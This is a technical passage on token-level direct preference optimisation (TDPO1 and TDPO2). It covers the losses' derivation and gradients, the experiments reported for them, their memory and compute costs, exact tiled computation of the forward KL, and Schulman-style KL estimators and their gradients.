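Let K_w and K_l be the sequential forward KLs along the chosen and rejected responses:

K = Σ_t KL( π_ref(· | x, y_<t) || π_θ(· | x, y_<t) )

With the trainable policy in place of π_opt, the negative log-probability of the recorded preference is the first version of the loss, TDPO1:

L_TDPO1 = −log σ( margin − β · (K_l − K_w) )

The margin is the same as in ordinary DPO. Computing K_w and K_l requires both models' full next-token distributions at every position, which takes far more memory than computing the log-ratios alone.

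In TDPO1, moving away from the reference raises the loss only on the rejected response, whereas a KL penalty would raise it on both. K_w enters the loss with the opposite sign to K_l, so more divergence on the chosen response lowers the loss. If K_w and K_l are equal, they cancel, however large they are. The KL terms for any opening tokens the two responses share also cancel, so TDPO1, like DPO, places no constraint on the policy there.

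In a DPO step on a chosen token, the policy's current probabilities determine the proportions in which the logits change. TDPO1 adds K_w to the loss, so the reference model's probabilities determine them instead. Suppose the chosen response continues with "blue", and training has already moved the probabilities of "blue" and two alternatives from the reference model's 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. DPO then changes the three logits in the proportions 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, while TDPO1 changes them in the proportions 0.5, −0.3 and −0.2. All these numbers are multiplied by a common factor for the whole preference pair. TDPO1 therefore keeps raising the logit of a chosen token as its probability approaches 1, where DPO's changes shrink.

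Zeng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the loss's gradient. They observe that the term for the chosen response speeds up training and increases the divergence on that response. For the rejected response, the gradient reduces the divergence, as they intended. The KL difference also changes each pair's weight in the gradient through the factor σ(−margin + β · (K_l − K_w)), so a pair has more influence when the policy has drifted further on its rejected response than on its chosen one.

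### TDPO2: the stop-gradient and α

Since they valued stability over speed, Zeng and colleagues removed the gradient of K_w in a second version, TDPO2:

L_TDPO2 = −log σ( margin − α · β · (K_l − sg(K_w)) )

The stop-gradient operator, sg, leaves a number unchanged but makes the training software treat it as a constant when computing gradients. K_w still affects how much the pair counts, but no part of the update directly increases it. The new coefficient α sets the strength of the KL difference. Neither change follows from the derivation. When α is not 1, the loss is no longer the negative log-probability of the preference under the model that Zeng and colleagues derived.

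The stop-gradient also helps at the opening tokens that both responses share. The KL terms for these tokens still cancel in the value of the loss, but only the copy in K_l has a gradient, so TDPO2 pulls the policy back towards the reference model there. In DPO and TDPO1, these tokens contribute no gradient.

On the rejected response, the strength of the constraint depends on whether α is above 1. Let p be the reference model's probability for a rejected token and q the policy's current probability for it. A gradient step changes the token's logit in proportion to

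−1 + (1 − α) · q + α · p

When α is between 0 and 1, the last two terms form a weighted average of two probabilities, so the total stays negative. The KL term can change the update, but training continues to push the rejected token down. When α is greater than 1, the push stops for any rejected token whose reference probability p exceeds 1/α, or 0.2 when α = 5. For example, if p = 0.9 and α = 2, the total reaches zero when the policy's probability has fallen to 0.8, and training holds the token there. With α = 5, it stops at 0.875. This calculation assumes the logits at each prefix can move independently. In a real model, all prefixes share the same parameters, so updates at one prefix also affect others.

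### The three losses on one pair

Suppose β = 0.1, α = 0.5, and the chosen response's log-ratio is 3 higher than the rejected one's, which gives a margin of 0.3. The table shows the losses for three combinations of sequential KLs (in nats).

| K_w | K_l | DPO | TDPO1 | TDPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 0.554 | 0.854 | 0.693 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.554 | 0.474 | 0.513 |
| 24 | 30 | 0.554 | 0.854 | 0.693 |

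With K_w = 4 and K_l = 10, the difference of 6 nats lowers the quantity inside σ from 0.3 to −0.3 for TDPO1 and to 0 for TDPO2. Both losses are higher than DPO's because the policy has drifted further on the rejected response than on the chosen one.

Raising K_w to 12 brings both the TDPO1 and TDPO2 losses below DPO's, although the policy is now further from its reference. At K_w = 4, an extra nat of divergence on the chosen response lowers the TDPO1 loss by about 0.06, so the gradient through K_w pushes that divergence up. TDPO2 has no such effect during training because no gradient passes through its K_w term.

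In the bottom row, both KLs are 20 nats higher than in the top row, but all the losses are the same. The TDPO2 gradient still acts on K_l. At K_w = 4 and K_l = 10, an extra nat of divergence on the rejected response raises the TDPO2 loss by about 0.025, compared with 0.06 for TDPO1. These increases are the same at K_w = 24 and K_l = 30, so they don't grow as the policy moves away from its reference on both responses.

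### What the derivation assumes

The assumption that token rewards add up to the response's reward is mild, because the whole reward can always be assigned to the last token. Zeng and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the Bradley–Terry model is equivalent to the regret preference model, in which judges compare the advantages of decisions rather than their rewards.

The equivalence holds for the advantages of any policy, because the value of the prompt cancels. Preference labels are therefore no basis for choosing the reference model's advantages over another policy's. Zeng and colleagues chose the reference model's, which produces the forward KL. If preferences followed some other reward structure, or if the policy did not solve the objective at every prefix, the link between advantages and log-ratios would not hold.

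*TokenRatio* objects instead that TDPO's preference model still compares whole responses, even though its loss is divided among tokens. A label shows only which response has the larger total, so a good choice at one prefix can offset a bad choice at another. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that TDPO leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit, and propose a preference model for individual tokens.

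TDPO also takes its prefixes from the dataset, while RLHF averages over prefixes that the policy produces. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TGDPO*, make the same substitution and call it a relaxation. If the prefixes came from the policy, each change to the policy would change the distribution of prefixes, and the problem at a single position would have no simple solution. With fixed prefixes, the solution is the exponential formula above. But because its prefixes are fixed, TDPO, unlike HyPO, cannot detect drift towards responses outside the data.

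Zhu and colleagues instead keep the leftover partition functions until the end of the derivation, as a number δ added to the difference between the responses' log-ratio terms, and then drop δ. They argue that because δ doesn't depend on the policy and σ is an increasing function, σ(difference + δ) and σ(difference) increase in the same directions.

That is true for a single pair, but over a whole dataset δ affects how much each pair counts and can move the optimum. If 80% of judges prefer one of two responses, the best fit makes the difference plus δ equal to log 4, or 1.39. Without δ, training would make the difference itself equal to 1.39. TDPO avoids this approximation by using advantages, but it has to compute the KLs.

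### The original experiments

Zeng and colleagues compared the losses on the film-review task, starting from a GPT-2 Large model fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. The model had to continue the opening of a review, and a separate classifier scored how positive the result was. At intervals during training, they recorded the average reward and the average sequential KL from the reference model. Both versions of TDPO achieved a higher reward than DPO at the same KL, and TDPO2 did best.

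TDPO2 also kept the KLs on the chosen and rejected responses closer together than DPO did. TDPO1 controlled them less well than TDPO2, as one would expect from the sign of K_w. The researchers tried α = 1, 1.5, 2 and 5, and larger values made the reward harder to optimise. This would follow if a large α stops the policy from moving probability away from likely tokens in rejected responses. They set α to 0.5 for the remaining experiments.

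The comparison has two limitations. It is unclear which direction of KL the main plot shows, because its caption defines the gap between responses with the forward KL, but an appendix has separate plots for forward KL. Also, the only DPO setting described is β = 0.1. Changing β also changes how far DPO moves from its reference model, so tuning DPO might provide part of TDPO's benefit.

The next experiment used Anthropic HH, a dataset of single-turn conversations with preference labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on the chosen responses to make a reference model, and then trained it with each method. They also included f-DPO with a forward KL, which replaces the reverse KL in DPO's original objective. Accuracy measures how well the generated responses match the chosen ones in the test set, though the paper gives few details. To measure diversity,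 they sampled 25 responses and calculated their predictive entropy, which is higher when the outputs are more varied.

| Method | Accuracy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| f-DPO (forward KL) | 54.71% | 4.708 |
| DPO | 59.43% | 3.196 |
| TDPO1 | 60.08% | 4.727 |
| TDPO2 | 67.33% | 4.915 |

TDPO1 already achieved most of the gain in entropy, with nearly the same entropy as f-DPO. Both methods involve a forward KL, so this result fits forward KL's mass-covering tendency. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came with TDPO2, which beat TDPO1 by more than seven percentage points. But TDPO2 differs from TDPO1 in both the stop-gradient and the value of α, and the table doesn't separate their effects. The table also has no error bars, and higher entropy alone doesn't show that the extra variety is useful.

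GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO, TDPO1 and TDPO2 all won at least half of the comparisons at a sampling temperature of 0.75. The researchers then used MT-Bench to test the models trained on Anthropic HH, again with GPT-4 as the judge. TDPO2 had a higher win rate than the fine-tuned starting model, PPO, DPO and TDPO1.

Later comparisons of TDPO with DPO have had mixed results. In *TokenRatio*, for instance, TDPO averaged lower than DPO over six benchmarks with Mistral 7B (58.41 against 59.30) but higher with Llama 3 8B (67.91 against 66.24).

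### CHiP and other multimodal models

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, reuse the TDPO2 term to reduce hallucinations in models that answer questions about images. Such models often mention objects that are not in the picture. CHiP's loss has four parts. One is ordinary DPO on whole responses, and another gives extra weight to the segments where the chosen and rejected responses differ. A third compares the same response with the original image and with a noisy copy of it. The last part, with a weight of 0.1, is

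sg(β · K_w) − β · K_l

In TDPO2, the KL difference is inside −log σ, so the loss rises as K_l rises. CHiP adds the difference directly to the loss without reversing its sign, so the loss falls as K_l rises. Only K_l has a gradient, so CHiP's formula as printed pushes the policy away from its reference on rejected responses, the opposite of what TDPO2 does. The forward KL has no upper limit, so this part of the loss has no lower limit. CHiP's released code may differ from the printed formula.

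Fu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 5,000 preference pairs. They then removed the image, segment-level and token-level parts of the loss in turn, always keeping ordinary DPO. Without the token-level part, the share of responses with a hallucinated object on Object HalBench rose from 4.92% to 6.08%, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench rose from 39.63% to 40.75%. Both changes favour the token-level part but are small. Object HalBench has 300 test cases, so its difference amounts to three or four responses.

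Training the model with TDPO alone, keeping the KL difference inside −log σ, gave a hallucination rate of 9.56% on Object HalBench, compared with 11.03% for DPO. The full CHiP loss lowered the rate to 4.92%, so most of CHiP's benefit must come from combining its other parts with DPO.

*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026), another method for reducing hallucinations in image-and-text models, also uses a sequential KL with a stop-gradient to keep the policy near its reference at each token. It defines this KL as the reverse divergence, KL(π_θ || π_ref), whereas the TDPO derivation leads to the forward one.

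## What the reference model and the full-vocabulary KL cost

Ordinary DPO runs a reference model alongside the policy. TDPO runs the same two models and also compares their full next-token distributions at every position. Removing the reference model shortens training by about a fifth to a quarter, and developers can avoid most of its memory use without changing the loss. The full-vocabulary KL mainly increases memory use. A simple implementation needs tens of gigabytes per batch, but the KL can be computed exactly with far less.

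### Forward passes and frozen weights

For each preference pair, DPO runs the policy and the reference model over both responses. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, count this as four forward passes, each a single run of a model over a text to obtain its next-token probabilities. ORPO has no reference model and needs only two.

Dropping the reference model halves the forward passes but reduces the training arithmetic by only about 25%, because the policy also needs a backward pass to compute gradients. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. If a forward pass over one response counts as one unit, each pair takes two units for the reference model and six for the policy. Many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and repeating the policy's forward pass when the backward pass needs them. The policy then takes eight units, and the saving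 falls to about 20%.

Measured savings are close to these figures. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared DPO with their reference-free loss on eight H100 GPUs, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model. SimPO took roughly 20% less time and used about 10% less peak memory per GPU. In *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (2026), training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four A100s took 4 hours 20 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 11 minutes with SimPO, a saving of 27%.

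Removing the reference model saves only 10% of the memory because a frozen model takes much less memory than one in training. In a common set-up, each of the policy's parameters takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. With 8 billion parameters each, the policy takes 128 GB and the reference model 16 GB, usually split across several GPUs. The policy's intermediate results also take memory, which makes the reference model's share even smaller.

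Even this 10% memory saving depends on how developers implement DPO. Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with a "vanilla" DPO implementation, which keeps the reference model in memory throughout training. They note that DPO could match SimPO's memory use if developers ran the reference model separately from the optimisation, but that this wasn't standard practice. The time saving is harder to match, because DPO still has to run the reference model at least once.

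### Training without a second copy of the weights

The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities for a fixed dataset never change. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, describes running the initial model over the whole preference dataset, storing the log-probabilities, and then training the policy without loading the reference model. This helped the developers run DPO on a 70-billion-parameter model, for which a 16-bit reference copy would take 140 GB.

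*Tulu 3* also ran the chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately. The usual DPO code joins them into one batch, which doubles the batch size. With separate passes, the backward pass still needs stored results from both responses, but the software can free the temporary results of one before it starts on the other. In a test with Llama 3.1 on eight H100s, the cache and the separate passes together reduced peak memory and left the training losses nearly identical.

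A cache always saves memory during training, but it saves time only if it is used more than once. For a single epoch, computing the cache takes two units per pair, the same as running the reference model during training. For three epochs, the total falls from 24 units to 20. Developers who test several values of β can save more by using the same cache for every run.

Hugging Face's DPO trainer has a caching option, but it doesn't work with streamed datasets. It also doesn't work when the trainer periodically updates the reference model, because the stored values would go out of date. Users also can't combine it with Liger, a package of GPU programs that also saves memory.

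Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also avoids a second copy. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices called adapters. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 16 consists of two matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Switching off the adapters restores the model from which training started, so one set of weights can serve as both policy and reference. Each pair still needs four forward passes.

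This works only if the starting checkpoint has no adapters of its own. Otherwise, switching off every adapter recovers an earlier model, so developers have to merge the old adapter into the weights before training or keep a frozen copy of it.

LoRA also suits TDPO better than a cache of log-probabilities. With the adapters turned off, the model can compute the full reference distribution at every position, whereas the cache holds the probability of only one token per position.

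### Counting the tensors in TDPO's code

Zeng and colleagues print their loss as a short PyTorch function. It takes the logits of both models as tensors (arrays of numbers) with three dimensions: the number of sequences in the batch, their length and the size of the vocabulary. The code then performs these steps:

1. It applies a log-softmax to the policy's logits to get log-probabilities.
2. It applies a softmax to the reference model's logits to get probabilities.
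3. It takes the logarithm of the reference probabilities.
4. It picks out the log-probabilities of the tokens in the dataset and subtracts the reference model's from the policy's, which gives the log-ratios.
5. At every position, it subtracts the policy's log-probabilities from the reference model's for the whole vocabulary, multiplies by the reference probabilities and adds up the results. This gives the forward KL.

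Most of these steps create another tensor the size of the logits. The function also includes the ordinary DPO loss as an inactive line, so readers can compare what the two losses need when written in the same style.

| Full-size tensor | TDPO | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy logits | yes | yes |
| Reference logits | yes | yes |
| Policy log-probabilities | yes | yes |
| Reference log-probabilities | yes | yes |
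| Reference probabilities | yes | no |
| Difference between the log-probabilities (temporary) | yes | no |
| Difference times reference probabilities (temporary) | yes | no |
| Total | 7 | 4 |

Llama 3 models have 128,256 vocabulary entries. For a batch of 8 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, a full-size tensor holds 8 × 2,048 × 128,256 numbers, or about 2.1 billion. At 4 bytes per number, it takes 8.4 GB. Seven such tensors take 59 GB and four take 34 GB, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. These figures exclude the weights, the optimiser state and the gradients. The backward pass needs at least two more full-size tensors, for the gradients with respect to the policy's log-probabilities and logits, although the software has freed some of the original seven by then.

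Ordinary DPO can easily use less than 34 GB, because the software can run the reference model first and discard everything except one log-probability per position before it runs the policy. This doesn't work for TDPO, which needs the reference model's whole distribution to compute the KL.

The tensor sizes depend on the vocabulary and the number of tokens, not the number of parameters, so they are largest relative to the weights in small models with large vocabularies. The smallest Llama 3.2 model has about 1.2 billion parameters, and its weights take 2.5 GB in 16-bit precision, less than a third of one such tensor. The problem was milder in the original TDPO experiments, which used GPT-2 and Pythia. Their vocabularies have about 50,000 entries, so the same batch would need 3.3 GB per tensor.

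Several simple changes reduce the total:

- **Smaller batches.** Processing one pair at a time and adding up the gradients gives the same update as processing four pairs together. Each tensor then takes 2.1 GB, but the GPU may work less efficiently.
- **Response tokens only.** The printed function computes a KL at every position it receives, including those in the prompt. Discarding the prompt positions first would halve the tensors if prompts make up half of the text.
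- **No gradients for the chosen response's KL.** TDPO2 applies a stop-gradient to this term, but only after the function has computed it in the same way as the rejected response's KL. Computing it without gradient tracking from the start would avoid storing results that the backward pass never uses.

Halving the numerical precision also halves the memory the tensors use, but it is risky with this code. The 16-bit format float16 rounds any probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero, and a vocabulary of 128,256 entries can easily contain such probabilities. The code then multiplies zero by the logarithm of zero, which is minus infinity, and the undefined result makes the whole loss undefined. The bfloat16 format mostly avoids this failure because it covers a much wider range, but it keeps only two or three significant digits.

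### Why caching becomes impractical

A cache of full distributions would let TDPO train without a reference model in memory. The forward KL at one prefix is

KL( π_ref || π_θ ) = Σ_i π_ref(i) · log π_ref(i) − Σ_i π_ref(i) · log π_θ(i)

where i runs over the vocabulary. The software could compute the first sum once and store it as a single number. The second sum changes whenever the policy changes, and calculating it again requires the reference model's probability for every token.

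A dataset of 60,000 pairs, slightly fewer than UltraFeedback has, contains 60 million response tokens if each response is 500 tokens long. The storage needed depends on what the cache holds for each token.

| Stored for each token | Total storage |
|---|---|
| One log-probability (32-bit) | 240 MB |
| Final hidden state, 4,096 numbers (16-bit) | 490 GB |
| Full distribution, 128,256 numbers (16-bit) | 15 TB |

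Ordinary DPO needs even less than 240 MB because its loss uses only the total log-probability of each response. Storing one 32-bit number for each of 120,000 responses takes 480 KB.

The full distributions are about 64,000 times as large as the cache of single log-probabilities. A training run would also have to read all 15 TB every epoch. If an epoch took two hours, storage would have to sustain about 2 GB per second. Fast drives can do this, but running the reference model again is usually simpler.

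The middle row of the table is a compromise that keeps the KL exact. A language model computes its logits by multiplying its final hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3 8B, by an output matrix. A cache of hidden states could therefore replace all of the reference model except this matrix, which takes about 1 GB. The cache would still need 490 GB, and the software would have to recompute the reference logits at every step. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens would take less space, but the KL would then be approximate.

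### Computing the exact KL in tiles

The KL at each position is a single number, so there is no need to hold the whole vocabulary in memory at once. Let a_i be the reference model's logit for token i and b_i the policy's. Define three sums over the vocabulary:

A = Σ_i exp(a_i)

B = Σ_i exp(b_i)

S = Σ_i exp(a_i) · (a_i − b_i)

The log-probabilities of token i are a_i − log A under the reference model and b_i − log B under the policy. Substituting these into the definition of the forward KL gives

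KL( π_ref || π_θ ) = S/A − log A + log B

A program can split the vocabulary into tiles of, say, a few thousand entries. For each tile, it computes the logits, adds their contributions to A, B and S, and discards the logits before starting the next tile. The result is exact apart from rounding.

In the three-word example, suppose the exponentiated logits of "blue", "grey" and "green" are 5, 3 and 2 for the reference model and 7, 2 and 1 for the policy. Normalising them gives the earlier probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for the reference model and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the policy. The first tile contains "blue" and "grey", and the second contains only "green".

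| After | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile | 8 | 9 | −0.466 |
| Second tile | 10 | 10 | 0.920 |

A and B are equal here, so their logarithms cancel and the KL is 0.920/10 = 0.092, which matches the value from the full distributions.

Implementations subtract the largest logit seen so far before exponentiating, so that the exponentials don't overflow. If a later tile contains a larger logit, they rescale the running sums to match. This technique, called a running log-sum-exp, also works when several GPUs each hold part of the vocabulary, since they need to exchange only their sums and largest logits for each position.

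The same sums also give the log-ratios used in ordinary DPO. For a dataset token y, the log-ratio is (b_y − log B) − (a_y − log A), so one pass over the vocabulary is enough to compute both parts of TDPO's loss. Reverse KL needs a similar sum, weighted by exp(b_i) instead of exp(a_i).

Computing the gradient doesn't require the full tensors either. The derivative of the forward KL with respect to the policy's logit for token i is π_θ(i) − π_ref(i). A program that has stored log A and log B for each position can recompute the logits one tile at a time during the backward pass and get both probabilities from them.

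TDPO multiplies every gradient in a pair by the same weight, which depends on the log-ratios and KLs of both complete responses. The program can compute this weight only after processing the whole pair, but it can then recompute the logits in the backward pass. In Llama 3 8B, the output matrix contains about 6.5% of the parameters, so recomputing both models' logits would add about 3% to the arithmetic of a DPO step.

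Developers can implement this calculation in two main ways. A chunked version uses ordinary PyTorch operations on the whole vocabulary but processes only some of the positions at a time. With 1,024 positions per chunk, each full-vocabulary tensor takes 0.5 GB instead of 8.4 GB. A fused kernel is a GPU program that combines several operations and keeps intermediate results in the chip's small, fast memory, so it can process the vocabulary in tiles without writing a complete set of logits to main memory. In both cases, the main inputs are the final hidden states, which take 0.13 GB per model for the batch of 8 sequences.

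Liger, the package that doesn't work with Hugging Face's caching option, is a collection of such kernels. According to its developers, whose figures the trainer's manual repeats, it raises multi-GPU throughput by 20% and cuts memory use by 60%. These figures are for language-model training in general, so they don't measure how much memory a fused kernel would save in DPO, let alone TDPO. The trainer has no built-in loss for TDPO or any other per-token KL over the full vocabulary, so anyone who wants a fused version of TDPO there would have to write or adapt one.

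### How much slower TDPO is

Zeng and colleagues don't report run times or memory use. In a later paper, *TokenRatio*, Nguyen and colleagues measured the run times of five methods on four H100s with the same batch size.

| Method | Run time | Relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 h 52 min | 1.00 |
| TDPO | 2 h 29 min | 1.33 |
| TBPO-A | 2 h 38 min | 1.41 |
| TBPO-Q | 2 h 52 min | 1.54 |
| TIS-DPO | 5 h 40 min | 3.04 |

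TDPO took a third longer than DPO. The paper doesn't name the model the researchers timed or describe how they computed TDPO's KL, and it gives no memory figures. Its training details also list two H100s for DPO and TDPO, not four, so the timings may come from separate runs. The 33% is therefore the overhead of one implementation, not a general estimate for the full-vocabulary KL.

A rough calculation suggests the KL itself should add much less. Its extra steps involve little arithmetic but move large tensors in and out of GPU memory. An H100 can move about 3.35 TB per second, so with 8.4 GB tensors the reading and writing should take about 0.05 seconds per batch, including the backward pass. The rest of a DPO step for an 8-billion-parameter model would take more than a second on one H100, even at the chip's peak speed. TDPO's high memory use could still slow training indirectly, for instance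 by forcing developers to process fewer sequences at a time.

The results for TBPO-A and TBPO-Q, the two methods that Nguyen and colleagues propose, also suggest that the sum over the vocabulary isn't the only source of delay. Both methods compare individual tokens and need a correction for each prefix. TBPO-A estimates a forward KL from sampled tokens, and TBPO-Q trains a small additional network to predict the log of the partition function. The researchers describe the overhead of these corrections as negligible, yet both methods took longer than TDPO. Their losses also differ from TDPO's in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the corrections.

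Some token-level methods are slow for reasons unrelated to KL. TIS-DPO took three times as long as DPO because it first trains two auxiliary models to estimate how much each token matters. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its own method takes about twice DPO's training time. The method needs an extra backward pass per sequence to measure token importance.

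All of these methods use fixed datasets, which avoids the much larger amount of computation needed to generate new responses during training. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a PPO run took about 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one machine for DPO, or about 14 times as much machine time. PPO's average scores were slightly lower, though the team hadn't tuned it extensively.

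## Estimating the KL instead of computing it

Estimating the KL from one sampled token per position avoids summing over the vocabulary and takes almost no extra memory. But the estimate is valid only if that token comes from the distribution the KL averages over, and even an estimate that is correct on average can have the wrong gradient.

### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, describes three estimators that are now standard. To estimate the reverse KL at a prefix s, sample a token z from the policy and let u = π_ref(z | s) / π_θ(z | s). Then

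k1 = −log u

k2 = (log u)² / 2

k3 = u − 1 − log u

The first, k1, is the token's log-ratio, which is right on average but can be negative. Lambert's example code for RLHF uses it, summed over the tokens of a generated response. k2 is never negative, but its average is slightly off. k3 adds u − 1 to k1. The average of u under the policy is 1, so k3 has the same average as k1. It is also never negative, because log u never exceeds u − 1.

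The table applies all three to the prefix "The sky is".

| Next token | Policy | Reference | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| grey | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| green | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| Average under the policy | | | 0.085 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

k1 and k3 both average to the reverse KL, but the standard deviation is 0.39 for k1 and only 0.08 for k3. Schulman found a similar pattern with pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.4 times for k2 and k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k2 was off by 25% on average, while k3 had no bias and slightly less variance than k2. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better.

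That conclusion doesn't hold for all distributions. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the policy gives one of them a probability of 0.001 while the reference model gives it 0.4. The true reverse KL is 0.50. If the policy produces this token, u is 400, k1 is about −6 and k3 is about 393. This happens in one sample out of 1,000, and in the other 999 k3 is 0.11. The standard deviation of k3 is therefore 12, compared with 0.2 for k1. In most batches the k3 estimate would be too low, and in an occasional batch the penalty would be enormous. Preference training can create such mismatches, because it lowers the probability of rejected tokens that are likely under the reference model.

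All these formulas assume that z comes from the policy. To estimate the forward KL in the same way, z must come from the reference model and u must be inverted. If the tokens come from neither the policy nor the reference model, the k3 result is still nonnegative but doesn't estimate either KL, according to the documentation for PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*. This is usually the case for tokens in an offline preference dataset.

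*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses a Rao–Blackwellised estimator to reduce the high variance of k1. Rao–Blackwellisation replaces a sampled quantity with its exact conditional average where that average can be computed. For a language model, this means sampling the prefixes and computing the full per-token KL at each one. The estimate is less noisy, but it again requires a sum over the vocabulary.

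### An unbiased value with the wrong gradient

The reverse KL is an average of log-ratios under the policy, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each token and how often each token occurs. Automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate captures only the first effect, because it treats the sampled token as fixed.

Let g be the gradient of log π_θ(z | s). The average of g under the policy is zero, because the probabilities always sum to one. The gradient of the reverse KL is therefore

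∇ Σ_z π_θ(z) · log( π_θ(z) / π_ref(z) ) = E[ k1 · g ] + E[ g ] = E[ k1 · g ]

with averages under the policy. Differentiating each estimator for a fixed token gives the following results.

| Estimator | Gradient for one sampled token | Average under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | g | zero |
| k2 | k1 · g | gradient of the reverse KL |
| k3 | (1 − u) · g | gradient of the forward KL |

The last row follows because E[g] is zero and E[u · g] is the sum of π_ref(z) · g over the vocabulary. The gradient of KL(π_ref || π_θ) is the negative of that sum.

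Differentiating k1 adds only noise to the update, even though its average value is the true KL. k2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its expected gradient is correct. Tang and Munos point out that k3 regularises the policy only by accident, because its whole expected gradient comes from u − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce variance. Multiplying this term by any constant λ leaves the estimate's average value unchanged but multiplies the expected gradient by λ.

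The same estimator can behave differently in the reward than in the loss. Reinforcement learning multiplies the reward by g, so subtracting β · k1 from the reward produces the correct term, −β · k1 · g. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient for k1 in the reward and an expected gradient of zero for k1 in the loss.

How much the direction of the KL matters depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In the example with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.4, a gradient step on the forward KL raises the rare token's logit about 60 times as much as a step on the reverse KL. The two penalties also have different optimal policies. Suppose the reference model gives equal probability to two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, and β is 0.1. The optimal policy produces the worse answer about once in 22,000 tries under a reverse-KL penalty, but about once in 21 under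 a forward-KL penalty.

Tang and Munos tested these effects by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a weak KL penalty. The k3 loss reached about the same reward at a given KL as the correct gradient, while the k1 loss produced the most KL for a given reward. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, using the smaller model's own samples. The two distributions start far apart in this task. The correct gradient reduced the reverse KL steadily, but k3 made little progress.

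*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) fixes the estimators by multiplying them by π_θ(z) / sg(π_θ(z)), where sg is the stop-gradient operator. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient is g. The paper's k4 estimator multiplies sg(k1) by this factor, so k4 has the value of k1 and the correct gradient, k1 · g.

Offline training avoids this error because a fixed dataset doesn't change with the policy, so differentiating an average over it gives that average's true gradient. But a k1 penalty on dataset tokens would lower their probabilities regardless of what the reference model assigns them. Forward KL is easier to estimate offline because its samples come from the frozen reference model. On average over tokens z sampled from that model, log( π_ref(z) / π_θ(z) ) equals the forward KL, and its gradient equals the forward KL's gradient.

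TDPO could use such an estimate, but its loss would then be biased, because the KL difference is inside −log σ. That function is convex, so noise in the KL estimate raises the average loss. It also changes the weight of each pair.

### Token-level and sequence-level gradients

Getting the gradient right at each prefix still doesn't give the gradient of the KL between whole responses. An early token affects which prefixes come later, and therefore the KL at those prefixes. Zhang and Ba write the two gradients side by side. With ρ_t for the log-ratio of the token at position t and g_t for the gradient of its log-probability, and with averages over responses from the policy,

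sequence-level gradient = E[ Σ_t ( ρ_t + ρ_(t+1) + … + ρ_T ) · g_t ]

token-level gradient = E[ Σ_t ρ_t · g_t ]

The sequence-level version penalises each token for its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens, while the token-level version penalises it only for its own.

In the earlier example, the policy chooses A first 90% of the time and B 10%, the reference is split evenly, and the two models differ again only after B. The token-level gradient pushes B's logit up with a strength of 0.198, because the policy chooses B less often than the reference does. The sequence-level gradient's push is weaker, at 0.165, because choosing B more often increases the divergence at the second token.

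The evidence on whether to use the sequence-level or token-level version comes from reinforcement learning rather than DPO, and the better choice depends on the goal. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, the sequence-level gradient reduced the KL faster than any token-level one. Zhang and Ba, who measured task performance, favour the token-level version for long chains of reasoning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, which uses a sequence-level KL, averaged 10.6% over seven test sets. GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt, averaged 31.2% with a token-level KL. Because WARP and GRPO are different algorithms, the KL may not explain the whole gap.

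Zhang and Ba also replace the frozen reference model with an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's weights, so the reference lags behind the policy. At each update, the new reference is η times the old one plus (1 − η) times the current policy, and η = 0.99 worked best. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 52.8% on six mathematics tests with the full method, compared with 50.3% with GRPO.

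### Exact for a few tokens, sampled for the rest

Top-k KL falls between using one sampled token and using the full vocabulary. For forward KL, the software computes the exact terms for the k tokens with the highest probability under the reference model. It then samples one token z from the rest and multiplies log( π_ref(z) / π_θ(z) ) by the reference model's total probability for all tokens outside the top k.

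In the three-word example with k = 1, the exact term for "blue" is −0.168. The other two words have a combined probability of 0.5, and sampling from them yields "grey" 60% of the time and "green" 40% of the time. The estimate is 0.034 with "grey" and 0.178 with "green", so its expected value is 0.092, the true forward KL. Without the sampled term, the estimate would always be −0.168, even though a KL divergence can't be negative.

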